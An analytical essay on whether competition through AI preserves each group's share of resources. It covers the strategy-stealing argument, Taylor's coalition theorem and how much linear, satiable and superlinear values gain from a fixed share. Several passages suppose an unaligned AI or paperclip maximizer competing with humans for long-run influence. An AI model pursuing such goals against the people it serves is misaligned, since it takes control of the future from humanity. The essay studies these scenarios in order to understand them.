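# Linear and satiable values when competition preserves each group's share of resources

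## What is share-preserving competition, and why might it hold?

Share-preserving competition is competition for resources in which each group keeps, for certain or on average, its initial *share*, meaning the fraction of all usable resources that it controls. The idea comes from writing about a future in which artificial intelligence can do almost any useful work. Groups with different values would then compete through their AI systems, first for money, energy and land on Earth and later, over very long periods, for the matter and energy of other stars and distant galaxies. A group that starts with 5% can expect to finish with 5% of a vastly larger total.

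How good it is for a group to keep its share depends on what the group values. Linear values are fulfilled in proportion to the resources devoted to them. Satiable values need only a bounded amount of resources to be fulfilled almost completely. Other values depend on the state of the whole world, including the parts that other groups control. But first we need a reason to think that groups would keep their shares at all.

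Competition does not usually preserve each group's share of resources. Firms fail and empires conquer their neighbours, often because one side is better at competing. AI could remove much of that difference by separating the work from the people it serves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates the separation with a parent who hires a security guard. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Similarly, AI systems could earn money and fight wars on behalf of any group, then hand over the proceeds for the group to use as it likes. Carlsmith finds this picture alien and thinks a good deal of it is questionable. It is useful because it isolates the question of whether the content of a group's values still helps or hurts it in competition when every group can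 get equally good labour.

At first sight, a group's values do not affect how well it competes. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare in the universe as possible, competing with a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, matter and security, so both can compete in the same way until the contest ends and each decides what to build.

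### The argument from copying

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a world in which unaligned AI (AI whose goals are not the ones people wanted it to have) controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties can expect one hundredth of the influence over the future. The humans together can therefore expect 99%.

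The argument that competition preserves each group's share depends on the assumption that the groups can keep up with one another. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. The name comes from game theory, where one player "steals" a strategy by using the one the other player could have used. The argument applies to any two groups with different values and equally useful AI, whether or not one of them is human.

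A blog essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, puts the same reasoning in terms of money. A hedge fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a competitor. It splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 that each trade the way the competitor does, so it can expect to keep at least 90% of the joint wealth. In another of the essay's examples, two investors start with $50 each and neither copies the other. One triples their money every year and the other doubles it. After ten years, the slower investor holds less than 2% of the total. Even a small difference in effectiveness, if it lasts, eventually leaves the less effective group with almost nothing, so the argument holds only if the groups fully match their rival.

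It also requires the total to be roughly fixed, so that groups compete only over their shares of it. Christiano thinks this is nearly true of the long-term future, because what is ultimately achievable depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Faster expansion into space would bring in more resources, but present decisions shift its timing by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So unless people cause extinction, their actions now mainly change how much weight different preferences will carry.

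### Taylor's theorem

The symmetry step has a formal version, which Christiano cites. Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, models the competition as a *unit-sum game*, a game in which the players' payoffs always add up to one. Each of $n$ players picks an action $A_i$. There is also some fact $X$ about the environment that the players may not know; in Taylor's earlier posts it was the colour of the sun. Player $i$ then receives $s_i(X, A_1, \dots, A_n)$ shares, under three conditions:

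- No player receives a negative amount.
- The amounts sum to one, whatever $X$ is and whatever anyone does.
- The game is symmetric: if two players swap actions they swap payoffs, so a player's identity makes no difference.

The players are best thought of as equal packets of resources. A coalition of 99 players out of 100 then represents a group with 99% of the world's resources. The coalition's policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, that assigns an action to each member.

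Taylor proves that a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for a whole number $k$ above one, can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the shares in expectation if it knows everyone else's policies. The proof uses Christiano's division into groups. All outsiders are treated as a single rival, and the coalition is split into $k-1$ teams of the rival's size, with any leftover players free to act as they please. Each team draws its actions independently from the rival's policy, so each has the same expected payoff as the rival. These $k$ equal payoffs sum to at most one, so the rival gets at most $1/k$ in expectation and the coalition gets the rest.

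This works for every value of $X$. If the rival has correctly guessed some deep fact of physics that the majority doesn't know, the majority still benefits from the guess by adopting the rival's policy. The majority also doesn't need to be better organised than the rival, because only the members of each small team have to coordinate with one another.

The guarantee comes in steps, since the majority can only form whole copies of its rival:

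| Rival's fraction of the players | Whole copies the majority can form | Majority's own fraction | Share the theorem guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 2 | 70% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 1 | 60% | 50% |

The shortfall in the lower rows is real. A reply under Taylor's post points out that in some games a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the value. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the whole prize evenly (if all five agree, they all split it). A team of two picks one of each. If the other three all pick the same colour, they get nothing. Their best reply is to split two and one, which puts one member of each team on the less popular colour, so three fifths of the players get only half of the prize. Even inside the model, then, the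 claim that a group keeps its share is exact only when the rival's size divides evenly into the majority's. It is a good approximation when the rival is small.

### What a group copies, and why influence must be flexible

Taylor saw a problem with copying a rival's actions. The best way to gather resources depends on an agent's situation, so repeating a rival's exact moves in a different situation would achieve little. An action in the model therefore has to be something like a method for turning one's own situation into a plan, and Taylor did not see how to interpret another agent's behaviour as such a method.

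In the comments on his essay, Christiano replies to a similar worry that the copier need not observe the rival, because its AI can use whatever procedure the rival would have used to find a strategy. This reply depends on the copier having equally capable AI. As *A Rough Perspective* notes, knowing that a competing hedge fund trains a model on market data is useless to a fund without engineers. A fund with equally good engineers, however, may need to know very little else. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in those comments, doubted that people could keep up while still making the strategic decisions themselves. For example, someone playing chess against a superhuman program can see that it is taking the better squares, but can respond effectively only by letting another program choose every move.

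Christiano also requires the copied strategy to produce *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose final use people can decide later. Money is a clear example, since a group can follow an unaligned AI's plan for getting rich and send the money to a different account. A plan that consists of making paperclips is no use to anyone else, but *A Rough Perspective* points out that nobody needs to copy it, because making paperclips does not increase the maker's share. If a paperclip maximizer holds 10% of resources and turns it all into paperclips, everyone else loses no more than that 10%.

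Christiano insists on flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal can start building towards it today. If humans could keep up only by committing to a goal just as early, they might hold 99% of the future but have locked it into a mistake. Flexible influence lets them compete now and decide what they want later. The theorem requires something similar for a more technical reason. Its payoffs must be in something every player can hold, which is true of shares of resources but not of happiness or paperclips.

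Wei Dai objected that an unaligned AI is trying to reach some particular end, not to acquire influence in general, so a group that has not settled its ends cannot run the same search. Christiano agreed that this was the point at issue, because the assumption is that good plans for affecting the long-term future translate into plans for acquiring flexible influence. He thinks this is most plausible for gathering resources and much less plausible for something like a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre may advance one set of values in a way that no other side can reproduce.

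### Majorities, minorities and averages

The argument works better for larger groups. Christiano notes that many strategies work by favouring people who share one's values, and that a group can copy these only if its own values are at least as common as its rival's. A majority can therefore copy a minority, but not the reverse. A group with a 1% share can imitate another group of that size, but it cannot divide itself into 99 parts to imitate the rest of the world.

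In an example from Taylor's post, each player chooses a number from 1 to 100, and those who made the most popular choice split the prize equally. A coalition with 51% of the players secretly picks a number at random and has every member choose it. An outsider has a one in a hundred chance of guessing the number, so the outsiders, who are 49% of the players, can expect at most 1% of the prize, even though the game is symmetric. Taylor therefore gives up on finding good general strategies for coalitions short of a majority.

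Christiano expects that, in practice, a large coalition would often stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. That is reassuring if the minority is a dangerous AI, but less so if it is a small community with unusual values. For a small group to keep its share, something besides copying has to restrain larger groups, such as secure property rights, a settlement that nobody finds worth breaking, or the other groups' failure to form a coalition. The premise that every group keeps its share is therefore stronger than anything Taylor proved.

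Her result also concerns expected shares. If a hundred equal groups held a fair lottery and the winner took everything, each would still have an expected share of 1%, but 99 of them would finish with nothing. A group may care a great deal whether it gets 1% of the universe for certain or a 1% chance of all of it. Christiano even suggests lotteries as a way for humans to concentrate their influence when they struggle to coordinate.

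### Where the assumption fails

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, sorted most of them into three groups.

One family of exceptions covers goals that make influence easier to gather. It may be easier to build AI systems or institutions that pursue easily checked results, and easier to coordinate around simple aims than complicated ones. People are also easier to persuade of some values than others. Christiano regards the failure to align AI as the most important exception. It belongs in this family because, if smart AI could only ever pursue paperclips, building it would be a good strategy only for people who value paperclips. Assuming that AI works equally well for every group rules out this exception.

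Another family arises because the real contest is not unit-sum. A group can threaten to destroy value, some groups want others to have less, and a small group can rely on large ones to provide common goods, such as avoiding extinction.

The remaining exceptions arise because people want things other than long-term influence. They want to stay alive and to keep talking to one another without being manipulated. They also want to spend some of their resources now, which leaves less to save. An AI without these wants is less vulnerable and spends less.

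Carlsmith suspects that the assumption fails in important ways. He worries most about agents with what he calls "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer would both refuse, since each wants the galaxy for something, and they could agree not to race in that way. A locust-like agent would burn it and would have no reason to join such an agreement. How much this example matters depends on whether the physics of space travel rewards such behaviour, which Carlsmith does not claim to know.

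Readers of Christiano's essay doubted the assumption more than he did. In a poll on its page, 23 named respondents estimated the probability that it is a good enough approximation to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%; Finnveden's was 21%. The group is small and self-selected and the question is vague, so the poll is weak evidence about the assumption itself. But it shows that people who know the argument well do not treat the assumption as established.

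Even if competition does preserve shares, how much a share is worth to a group depends on its values. Wei Dai noticed that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims: that a group can capture influence in proportion to its size, and that doing so would bring about an acceptable outcome. Getting from the first claim to the second requires a premise about values. *A Rough Perspective* makes that step in a single sentence, by assuming that half of the power is half as good as all of it. That is true for some values, but others would be almost fully satisfied by a thousandth of the power, and a few might be almost entirely unsatisfied by nine tenths.

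## How can values differ in what more resources are worth to them?

The assumption that half of the power is half as good as all of it describes only one way value can grow with resources. To compare it with others, let $x$ be the amount of resources a group controls, counting matter, energy, space and time together. Let $V(x)$ be the value, by the group's own standards, that it could get from those resources if it used them as well as possible and wasted nothing.

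Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) sort moral views by the same function in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. They ask how hard it would be to reach a future that achieves most of what is possible, and much of their answer depends on how $V$ grows.

### The shapes a value can have

In the table, $k$ is the value of one unit of resources and $a$ is a fixed amount of resources.

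| Shape | Formula | Something a group might want | Effect of doubling $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $V = kx$ | As many happy lives as possible | Doubles the value |
| Concave without a bound | $V = \log x$ | New discoveries, each costing twice as much as the last | Adds the same amount every time |
| Bounded | $V = 1 - e^{-x/a}$ | A very good life for everyone now alive | From $a$ to $2a$: 0.63 to 0.86. From $5a$ to $10a$: 0.993 to 0.99995 |
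| Threshold | $V = 0$ below $a$, $1$ from $a$ upwards | One telescope of a certain size | None, unless $x$ crosses $a$ |
| Superlinear | $V = x^2$ | One connected structure, for the sake of the links between its parts | Quadruples the value |

In the bounded formula, $a$ determines the satiation level. A group with $a$ units has 63% of the maximum, with $3a$ it has 95%, and with about $4.6a$ it has 99%. For a threshold value the satiation level is $a$ itself, and a group that falls just short of it gets nothing. (The logarithm falls without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so $\log(1+x)$ is a better formula for a group that might end up with nothing.)

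Tyler John, a researcher trained in philosophy, thinks that many moral outlooks imply superlinear values, though such values may look contrived. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, he attributed them to basically any outlook on which a properly arranged whole is worth more than its parts. That seems too broad, because such an outlook implies superlinear values only if the value of a whole always grows more than in proportion to its size. A cathedral is worth more than a heap of its stones, but once it is finished, more stones add no value.

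In practice, a bounded value can be nearly linear instead of satiable. When $x$ is much smaller than $a$, $1 - e^{-x/a}$ is almost exactly $x/a$, which is linear. A group that could never get more than a hundredth of $a$ would therefore behave like a group with a linear value. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to views that put an upper bound on the value of the entire universe. The universe may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. In that case, everything that people and their descendants do changes the total only slightly, and a smooth value function is nearly linear over so small a change.

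Most real agents care about several things. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, points out that an agent with both satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall. An AI with many goals would still have a use for the rest of the universe if just one of those goals could never be fully satisfied.

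A group can want more resources but lose little by not getting them. Suppose 99.9% of what a group values is satiable and 0.1% is linear, and that the satiable part levels off far below 1% of all resources. With 1% of resources, the group gets nearly all of the satiable value and a hundredth of the linear value, or about 99.901% of the maximum value. It still has a reason to take the other 99% of resources, but doing so would add less than a thousandth of the maximum value.

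Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside the superlinear and unbounded concave shapes. They object that superlinear views are "ultra-fanatical" because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. Even in the mild case $V = x^2$, a group would accept almost a 75% chance of losing everything if it would otherwise double its resources, whereas a group with a linear value would accept at most a 50% chance.

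They object that unbounded concave views combine the faults of the other shapes. Like bounded views, they make the worth of one region depend on what exists elsewhere. Like linear views, they are open to the charge of fanaticism, which here means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous success to the certainty of something very good. But this charge has little force against a logarithmic value at sizes that anyone could reach. MacAskill estimates that our civilisation could affect about $10^{22}$ stars. If value is $\log_2(1+x)$, where $x$ is the number of stars, one star is worth 1 and all of them together are worth about 73. A group with this value would give up a guaranteed star for a gamble on all of them only if the chance of winning were better than about 1 in 73. With a linear value, any chance better than about 1 in $10^{22}$ would be enough.

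Both objections concern whether a moral view is plausible, which is the question Moorhouse and MacAskill were asking. They don't show that nobody will hold such a value, and a group can compete for resources to promote a value even if that value is implausible.

### Adding up value parcel by parcel

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that neither shape is *separable*. A value is separable if one can divide the world into parcels of resources, work out what each contributes without looking at the others, and add up the results. In symbols, $V(x+y) = V(x) + V(y)$. If this holds for all amounts, and more resources never make things worse, then $V$ must be linear, with $V(x) = kx$.

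With a bounded value, the worth of a group's resources is not the sum of what each parcel would be worth on its own. Suppose a group acquires ten parcels one after another, each of size $a$. The first adds 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09, while the tenth adds less than 0.0001. Even if the parcels are physically identical, what each one adds depends on how much the group already has. The same is true of a superlinear value, except that later parcels add more than earlier ones.

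If a group's values are linear, its branch in a distant galaxy can work out the best use of local resources while ignoring what happens elsewhere. If the group's values are bounded, the branch needs to know how much the other branches have already achieved to judge whether its own work is worth doing.

Separability concerns what people value for its own sake, not what is useful as a means. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, the economic value of producing a good depends on how much of it the rest of the world supplies and wants. Large civilisations may also get more from each unit of resources because they can specialise and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that such effects level off at large enough scales, so they call even total utilitarianism, which says the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, only approximately linear.

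So far $V$ has depended only on $x$, the group's own resources, but some values depend on more than that. MacAskill describes one in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of what makes one population better than another. He thinks a world full of near-identical blissful lives would be missing something, so in his theory an experience adds less value the more similar experiences already exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel with small lights above it. Each new experience brightens its own spot and the area nearby. The first experiences of a kind add value almost linearly, but later near-copies add less because no spot can exceed a certain brightness.

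Suppose two groups that hold this view each fill their galaxies with the same wonderful moment. Each group's copies reduce the worth of the other's, so neither group can calculate how much value its resources will produce until it knows what the other is building.

This is a global-condition value. Its function takes the whole allocation as its argument:

$$V(x_1, u_1;\ x_2, u_2;\ \dots;\ x_n, u_n)$$

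Here $x_j$ is the amount of resources that group $j$ controls and $u_j$ is how the group uses them. Someone who wants a universe without slavery has a value of this kind. Holding 99% of all resources doesn't give them what they want if the owner of the other 1% keeps slaves.

A total utilitarian also cares about what happens in other groups' territory, since happiness counts wherever it occurs. But the utilitarian's value is separable, so happiness elsewhere is a separate term in the sum and doesn't change what the utilitarian's own resources can contribute. The value of someone who wants slavery to exist nowhere can't be split into a sum in this way.

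### Scale, risk and exactingness

How value grows with resources is easy to confuse with a group's attitude to risk and with how strict its values are about the use of each unit.

Expected utility theory, a standard theory of rational choice, links how much an agent values additional resources to how it treats risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must never run in a circle. Its preferences must not jump suddenly when probabilities change slightly. Finally, mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must never reverse the agent's preference between them.

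Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by these numbers, giving extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. In a note to the essay, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, they explain how to find the value of any future in between. Someone compares having that future for certain with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability $p$ and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the $p$ at which they find the two options equally good.

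On this definition, the shape of $V$ also determines a group's attitude to risk. Suppose a fair coin toss either doubles a group's resources or halves them. The toss increases its resources by 25% on average, so a group with $V = kx$ accepts. A group with $V = \log x$ is indifferent, because doubling adds exactly as much value as halving removes. A group with bounded $V$ that already holds several times $a$ refuses, because doubling would add almost no value and halving would remove more.

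An exchange in the symposium shows how hard it is to discuss scale without discussing risk. MacAskill described a society with a very large and very happy population, complete scientific knowledge and no war, confined to the solar system until the Sun reaches the end of its life. If value is linear, this society achieves less than one part in $10^{22}$ of what is possible. It would then be better to take a gamble with a one in $10^{22}$ chance of filling every reachable star and extinction otherwise. MacAskill found that conclusion wild. John asked whether MacAskill's doubt was only about tiny probabilities, and what he would think if the larger outcome were certain. MacAskill answered that the problem went further, because he also balked at a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size.

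His answer is another gamble, and it is hard to see how he could have avoided one. When outcomes are certain, someone with a linear value and someone with the bounded value $1 - e^{-x/a}$ rank all amounts in the same order, because both prefer more to less. They disagree about how much better a larger amount is, and this definition of value uses gambles to give "how much better" a meaning.

An agent can value resources linearly and still avoid risk. Some decision theorists let an agent weight a gamble's better outcomes by less than their probability. Suppose an agent values galaxies linearly but squares the probability of winning. It values a 50% chance of 100 galaxies the same as 25 for certain, so it prefers a certain 40, although the gamble yields 50 on average. This agent violates the fourth condition above, and whether that is irrational is disputed. Someone could also agree that a reckless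 gamble has the higher value and still think it wrong to take, as Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, for example because it would impose the risk on other people.

Exactingness, which is independent of both, concerns how much value is lost when resources go to a use that is good but not the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most possible uses of matter are worth practically nothing compared with the best ones. Part of their evidence is a survey in which more than half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence for a claim about the whole future, since the survey measured reported intensity, not value per unit of resources. They also argue more generally that if the value of a use is the product of many factors, a low score on any one of them makes the whole product low.

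A group whose value is bounded can make up for poor use of its resources with quantity, even if its value is just as exacting about each unit as a linear one. Suppose a group uses resources $x$ with efficiency $q$, where 1 is the best possible use, and so gets $V(qx)$. If its value is linear and $q$ is 0.01, it loses 99% of the value it could have had. If its value is bounded and it holds $1000a$, the same efficiency leaves it with the equivalent of $10a$, which still gives it 99.995% of the maximum value.

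*No Easy Eutopia* calls any view "fussy" if it implies that few futures come close to the best, so the word covers both views that demand vast scale and views that demand precise use of resources. *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, treats the claim that value has an upper bound and the claim that the best uses are orders of magnitude better than most others as separate arguments. The distinction is useful when a group keeps its own share, because the group chooses how to use it. If the group knows what it values, it loses little of that share's value by needing a precise use. Needing a precise use matters more for the value the group gets by luck from everyone else's share. For example, neighbours raising happy children has value for someone who values any happy life, but probably none for someone who values one precise arrangement of atoms.

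### The dispute over "linear in resources"

Participants in the symposium disagreed about whether it makes sense to call a moral view linear in resources. A user named OscarD started the discussion by contrasting total utilitarianism, as a linear view, with average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person. MacAskill replied that the average view is also roughly linear if there is a possible being whose wellbeing grows in proportion to its resources. One could create that being, which he called Mr Utility Monster, and give it everything. The average would then be total wellbeing divided by the number of people who had ever lived, which is roughly constant.

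Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, doubted that the notion was useful. He expected each addition of resources to a fixed population to bring less value than the one before. Doubling the population might double the value, but he wasn't sure that this amounts to doubling the resources. MacAskill answered that twice as many people would need twice as many resources. He added that even a fixed population might not see diminishing returns if future technology could extend life indefinitely and wellbeing were proportional to the number of happy years.

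A small model shows that both men can be right. Suppose a person with $y$ units of resources has wellbeing $\log y$ (natural log), so a life with one unit is neither good nor bad. A planner who wants the highest total wellbeing has 100 units and then receives 100 more.

| | Total wellbeing with 100 units | Total wellbeing with 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Population fixed at 10 | 23 | 30 |
| Population chosen to maximise the total | 37 | 74 |

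With the population fixed at ten people, doubling the resources raises the total by less than a third. If the planner can choose the population, the best policy is to give each person about 2.7 units and create more people as resources arrive. Doubling the resources then raises the population from 37 to 74 and doubles the total. Each person gains from resources at the same diminishing rate in both rows, but the rows differ in whether creating another happy person counts as an improvement.

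$V(x)$ is the most value obtainable from $x$, so it depends on what the group is willing to vary. A total utilitarian is willing to vary the population and has a linear $V$. Someone who cares only about the people who already exist has a concave $V$, unless life extension works as MacAskill suggests. Mogensen's doubt is a good reason not to infer linearity from a theory of individual wellbeing, but the notion of linearity is still usable once the group's own standards determine what may vary.

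Mogensen also asked why diminishing returns should matter. He thought what matters is whether futures many orders of magnitude better than the likely one are achievable, and a bounded function allows this if its bound is high enough. MacAskill agreed in principle, but thought that people who believe in an upper bound do so because of common-sense intuitions, which place it very low. According to those intuitions, the happy society confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to the bound.

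Mogensen then gave a different reason to think value is bounded. If value has no upper limit, one can describe a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, each twice as valuable as the last and half as likely. Its average value is infinite, which the natural extension of expected utility theory to such gambles rules out. MacAskill agreed, but this argument weakens his previous reply because it requires a bound without implying where it lies. Someone persuaded by it could put the bound far above anything the reachable universe can provide, and would then behave almost exactly like someone with a linear value.

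### Fulfilment

To express how well a group does by its own standards, one can divide the value it gets by the most it could have got. This fraction is its *fulfilment*. If the value depends only on the group's own resources, $R$ is the total available and holding nothing counts as zero, then

$$F(x) = \frac{V(x)}{V(R)}$$

Fulfilment of a global-condition value is measured as a fraction of the value of the best feasible state of the whole world, which requires choosing an outcome to count as zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill choose extinction as zero. They treat a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go as the best feasible one, so that an outcome nobody could realistically reach doesn't set the standard. Under expected utility theory, a fulfilment of 0.3 means the group would be indifferent between what it has and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible outcome and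 a 70% chance of the zero outcome.

Fulfilment can rank different arrangements for the same group, but it can't show that one group is better off than another, because the numbers in $V$ have no common unit. Multiplying all of a group's values by ten, or adding three to each, doesn't change its choices. Giving each group's best outcome the value 1 is therefore a convention, and it doesn't show that those outcomes are equally good for the groups.

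Moorhouse and MacAskill show what goes wrong if one forgets this. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people might affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. For someone with a linear value, the best feasible outcome became a billion times better. The fulfilment provided by any fixed achievement, such as a thriving solar system, therefore fell to a billionth of its former level, though the achievement itself had not changed. Anyone who used fulfilment to weigh moral views against each other would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about such achievements, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd.

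Other ways of setting a common scale lead to different choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which gives a 90% chance of a happy society of modest size, with a bold one, which gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence among one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If every view's scale runs from 0 at extinction to 1 at the best feasible future, the cautious option scores much higher. If they adjust the scales so that value varies equally widely on each view, the two options score about the same. If they compare the views in pairs, looking for outcomes that have the same value on both, the bold option scores much higher.

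If a satiable group has a fulfilment of 0.99 and a linear group has 0.01, that doesn't mean the satiable group has 99 times as much of anything, or that the world would be better if more groups had satiable values. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is greater for an unbounded view than for a bounded one, so a hundredth of that larger difference may be worth more than the fraction suggests.

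## How much of what it wants does each kind of value get from a guaranteed share?

Suppose that a group with 1% of all usable resources is certain to keep that share, and that it neither trades with other groups nor cares what they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people and their descendants could affect at most 20 billion galaxies, so the group gets 200 million. If its value is linear, its fulfilment is 0.01. If its value is bounded, with $V = 1 - e^{-x/a}$, where $x$ is the number of galaxies it holds and $a$ is one galaxy, its fulfilment is less than 1 by about $10^{-87{,}000{,}000}$.

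In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) explains where a figure like 20 billion galaxies comes from. Because space is expanding, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Using an estimate of the density of galaxies, Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion lie within that distance, which he rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Together they contain between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars.

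The two kinds of value come apart further as the share shrinks:

| Share of the total | Galaxies | Fulfilment, linear value | Fulfilment, satiable value ($a$ = 1 galaxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 0.01 | Practically 1 |
| One in a million | 20,000 | 0.000001 | Practically 1 |
| One in a billion | 20 | 0.000000001 | 0.999999998 |
| One in 20 billion | 1 | 0.00000000005 | 0.63 |
| One in 200 billion | 0.1 | 0.000000000005 | 0.095 |

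If the roughly eight billion people now alive divided the galaxies equally, each would get about 2.5. That share would give one person's value a fulfilment of 0.92 if the value has a satiation level of this size.

One galaxy is also a generous allowance. In a worked example, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0.8 of the best feasible value on bounded views to a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who never spread beyond the solar system, like those in MacAskill's example from the symposium. The formula gives 0.8 when $x$ is about $1.6a$, so if one solar system achieves 0.8, three achieve 0.99. The 0.8 is illustrative, not an estimate, but anyone who shares the intuition behind it has a satiation level tens of billions of times smaller than a galaxy.

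### Share, total and satiation level

Let $N$ be the total amount of resources and $s$ the group's share, so that the group controls $x = sN$. For a linear value,

$$F = \frac{ksN}{kN} = s$$

The total cancels, so the group's fulfilment equals its share however large the universe turns out to be. For the bounded value,

$$F = \frac{1 - e^{-sN/a}}{1 - e^{-N/a}}$$

If $N$ is many times $a$, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so fulfilment depends on $sN/a$. A satiable group does well when its share of the total, $sN$, is comfortably above its satiation level, $a$. A fulfilment of 0.99 requires $sN$ to be about $4.6a$, which in the galaxy example is a share of one in 4.3 billion.

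A satiable group with a tiny share can therefore get much more of what it wants if total resources grow. Suppose a group has one millionth of all resources and $a$ is still one galaxy. If civilisation never leaves the Milky Way, the group has a millionth of a galaxy and a fulfilment of about 0.0000016. If civilisation fills the Local Group, the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies that include ours, the group's fulfilment is about 0.000055. If civilisation reaches 20 million galaxies, the group has 20 of them and practically everything it wants. A linear group with the same share has a fulfilment of 0.000001 in all three cases.

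In the Milky Way case the satiable group does hardly better than the linear one, because even the whole galaxy would not satiate it. But a satiable group never does worse than a linear one with the same share. If $V$ is concave and starts from zero, $V(sN)$ is at least $sV(N)$, so fulfilment is at least the share. This also holds for unbounded concave values. With $V = \log(1+x)$ and $x$ in galaxies, a 1% share gives a fulfilment of 0.81, and a share of one in a billion gives 0.13. For a superlinear value, fulfilment is less than the share. With $V = x^2$, a 1% share gives a fulfilment of 0.0001.

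The satiable group's high fulfilment depends on how much matter can be reached and used. The figure of 20 billion galaxies assumes travel at almost the speed of light. Ord notes that the reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light only a thousandth of the matter is within reach. The group with a billionth of the total then has a fiftieth of a galaxy instead of 20 galaxies, and its fulfilment drops from almost 1 to 0.02. Ord also notes that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies, so much of the total may be useless. These limits don't change the linear group's fraction, because they reduce its best feasible outcome in the same proportion as its share.

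Using resources more efficiently has the same effect as having a larger total. Suppose a group wants to run a fixed number of computations, perhaps to support a certain number of digital minds. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. On Ord's figures, a civilisation that waited 500 billion years might need only a trillionth of the energy per bit that it needs now, which would cut the group's satiation level by the same factor. He offers this only as an upper limit on the saving, since it may be that no hardware can work reliably at such low temperatures.

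### The cornucopia argument

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) apply similar reasoning to an economy. They assume, without argument, that AI far more capable than people has made the world enormously rich. A small fraction of output would then be enough to satisfy many values almost completely, if those values have diminishing returns.

Their main example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment, for 5% of world output. In 2017 the world produced about $81 trillion at market exchange rates, and 5% of that is roughly $530 for each of the 7.6 billion people they count. Output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion for 5% to pay for $40,000 each, which is 75 times the 2017 level, or about 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

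Growth on this scale takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. If the economy grew another tenfold after those six doublings, half a percent of output would cover the same income.

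They make the same point about foreign aid. If a poor state gives 0.1% of its output, the sum is too small to make much difference to anyone. An extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1%, so the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be crucial, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might not matter much. Wealth can also make it matter less how much a government cares. A planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals will allow factory farming in a poor society but restrict it once the society is rich enough, while a planner who doesn't care about animals at all will never restrict it.

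Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in such a world, it matters more that the powerful are at least slightly generous than how generous they are. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. They suggest that one way to secure it is for many actors with different values to shape the future, each with some real influence. Share-preserving competition would do this, so a satiable group that owns a millionth of the universe wouldn't need even slight generosity from a richer neighbour.

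The argument applies only to values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with others only for resources. A group's desire for its members to live well probably meets these conditions, but its desire for a particular hill where another group has built a temple does not.

### When growth does not rescue a small share

The hill example shows that a bounded want can still be hard to satisfy, because a larger universe contains more hills but not more of that particular hill.

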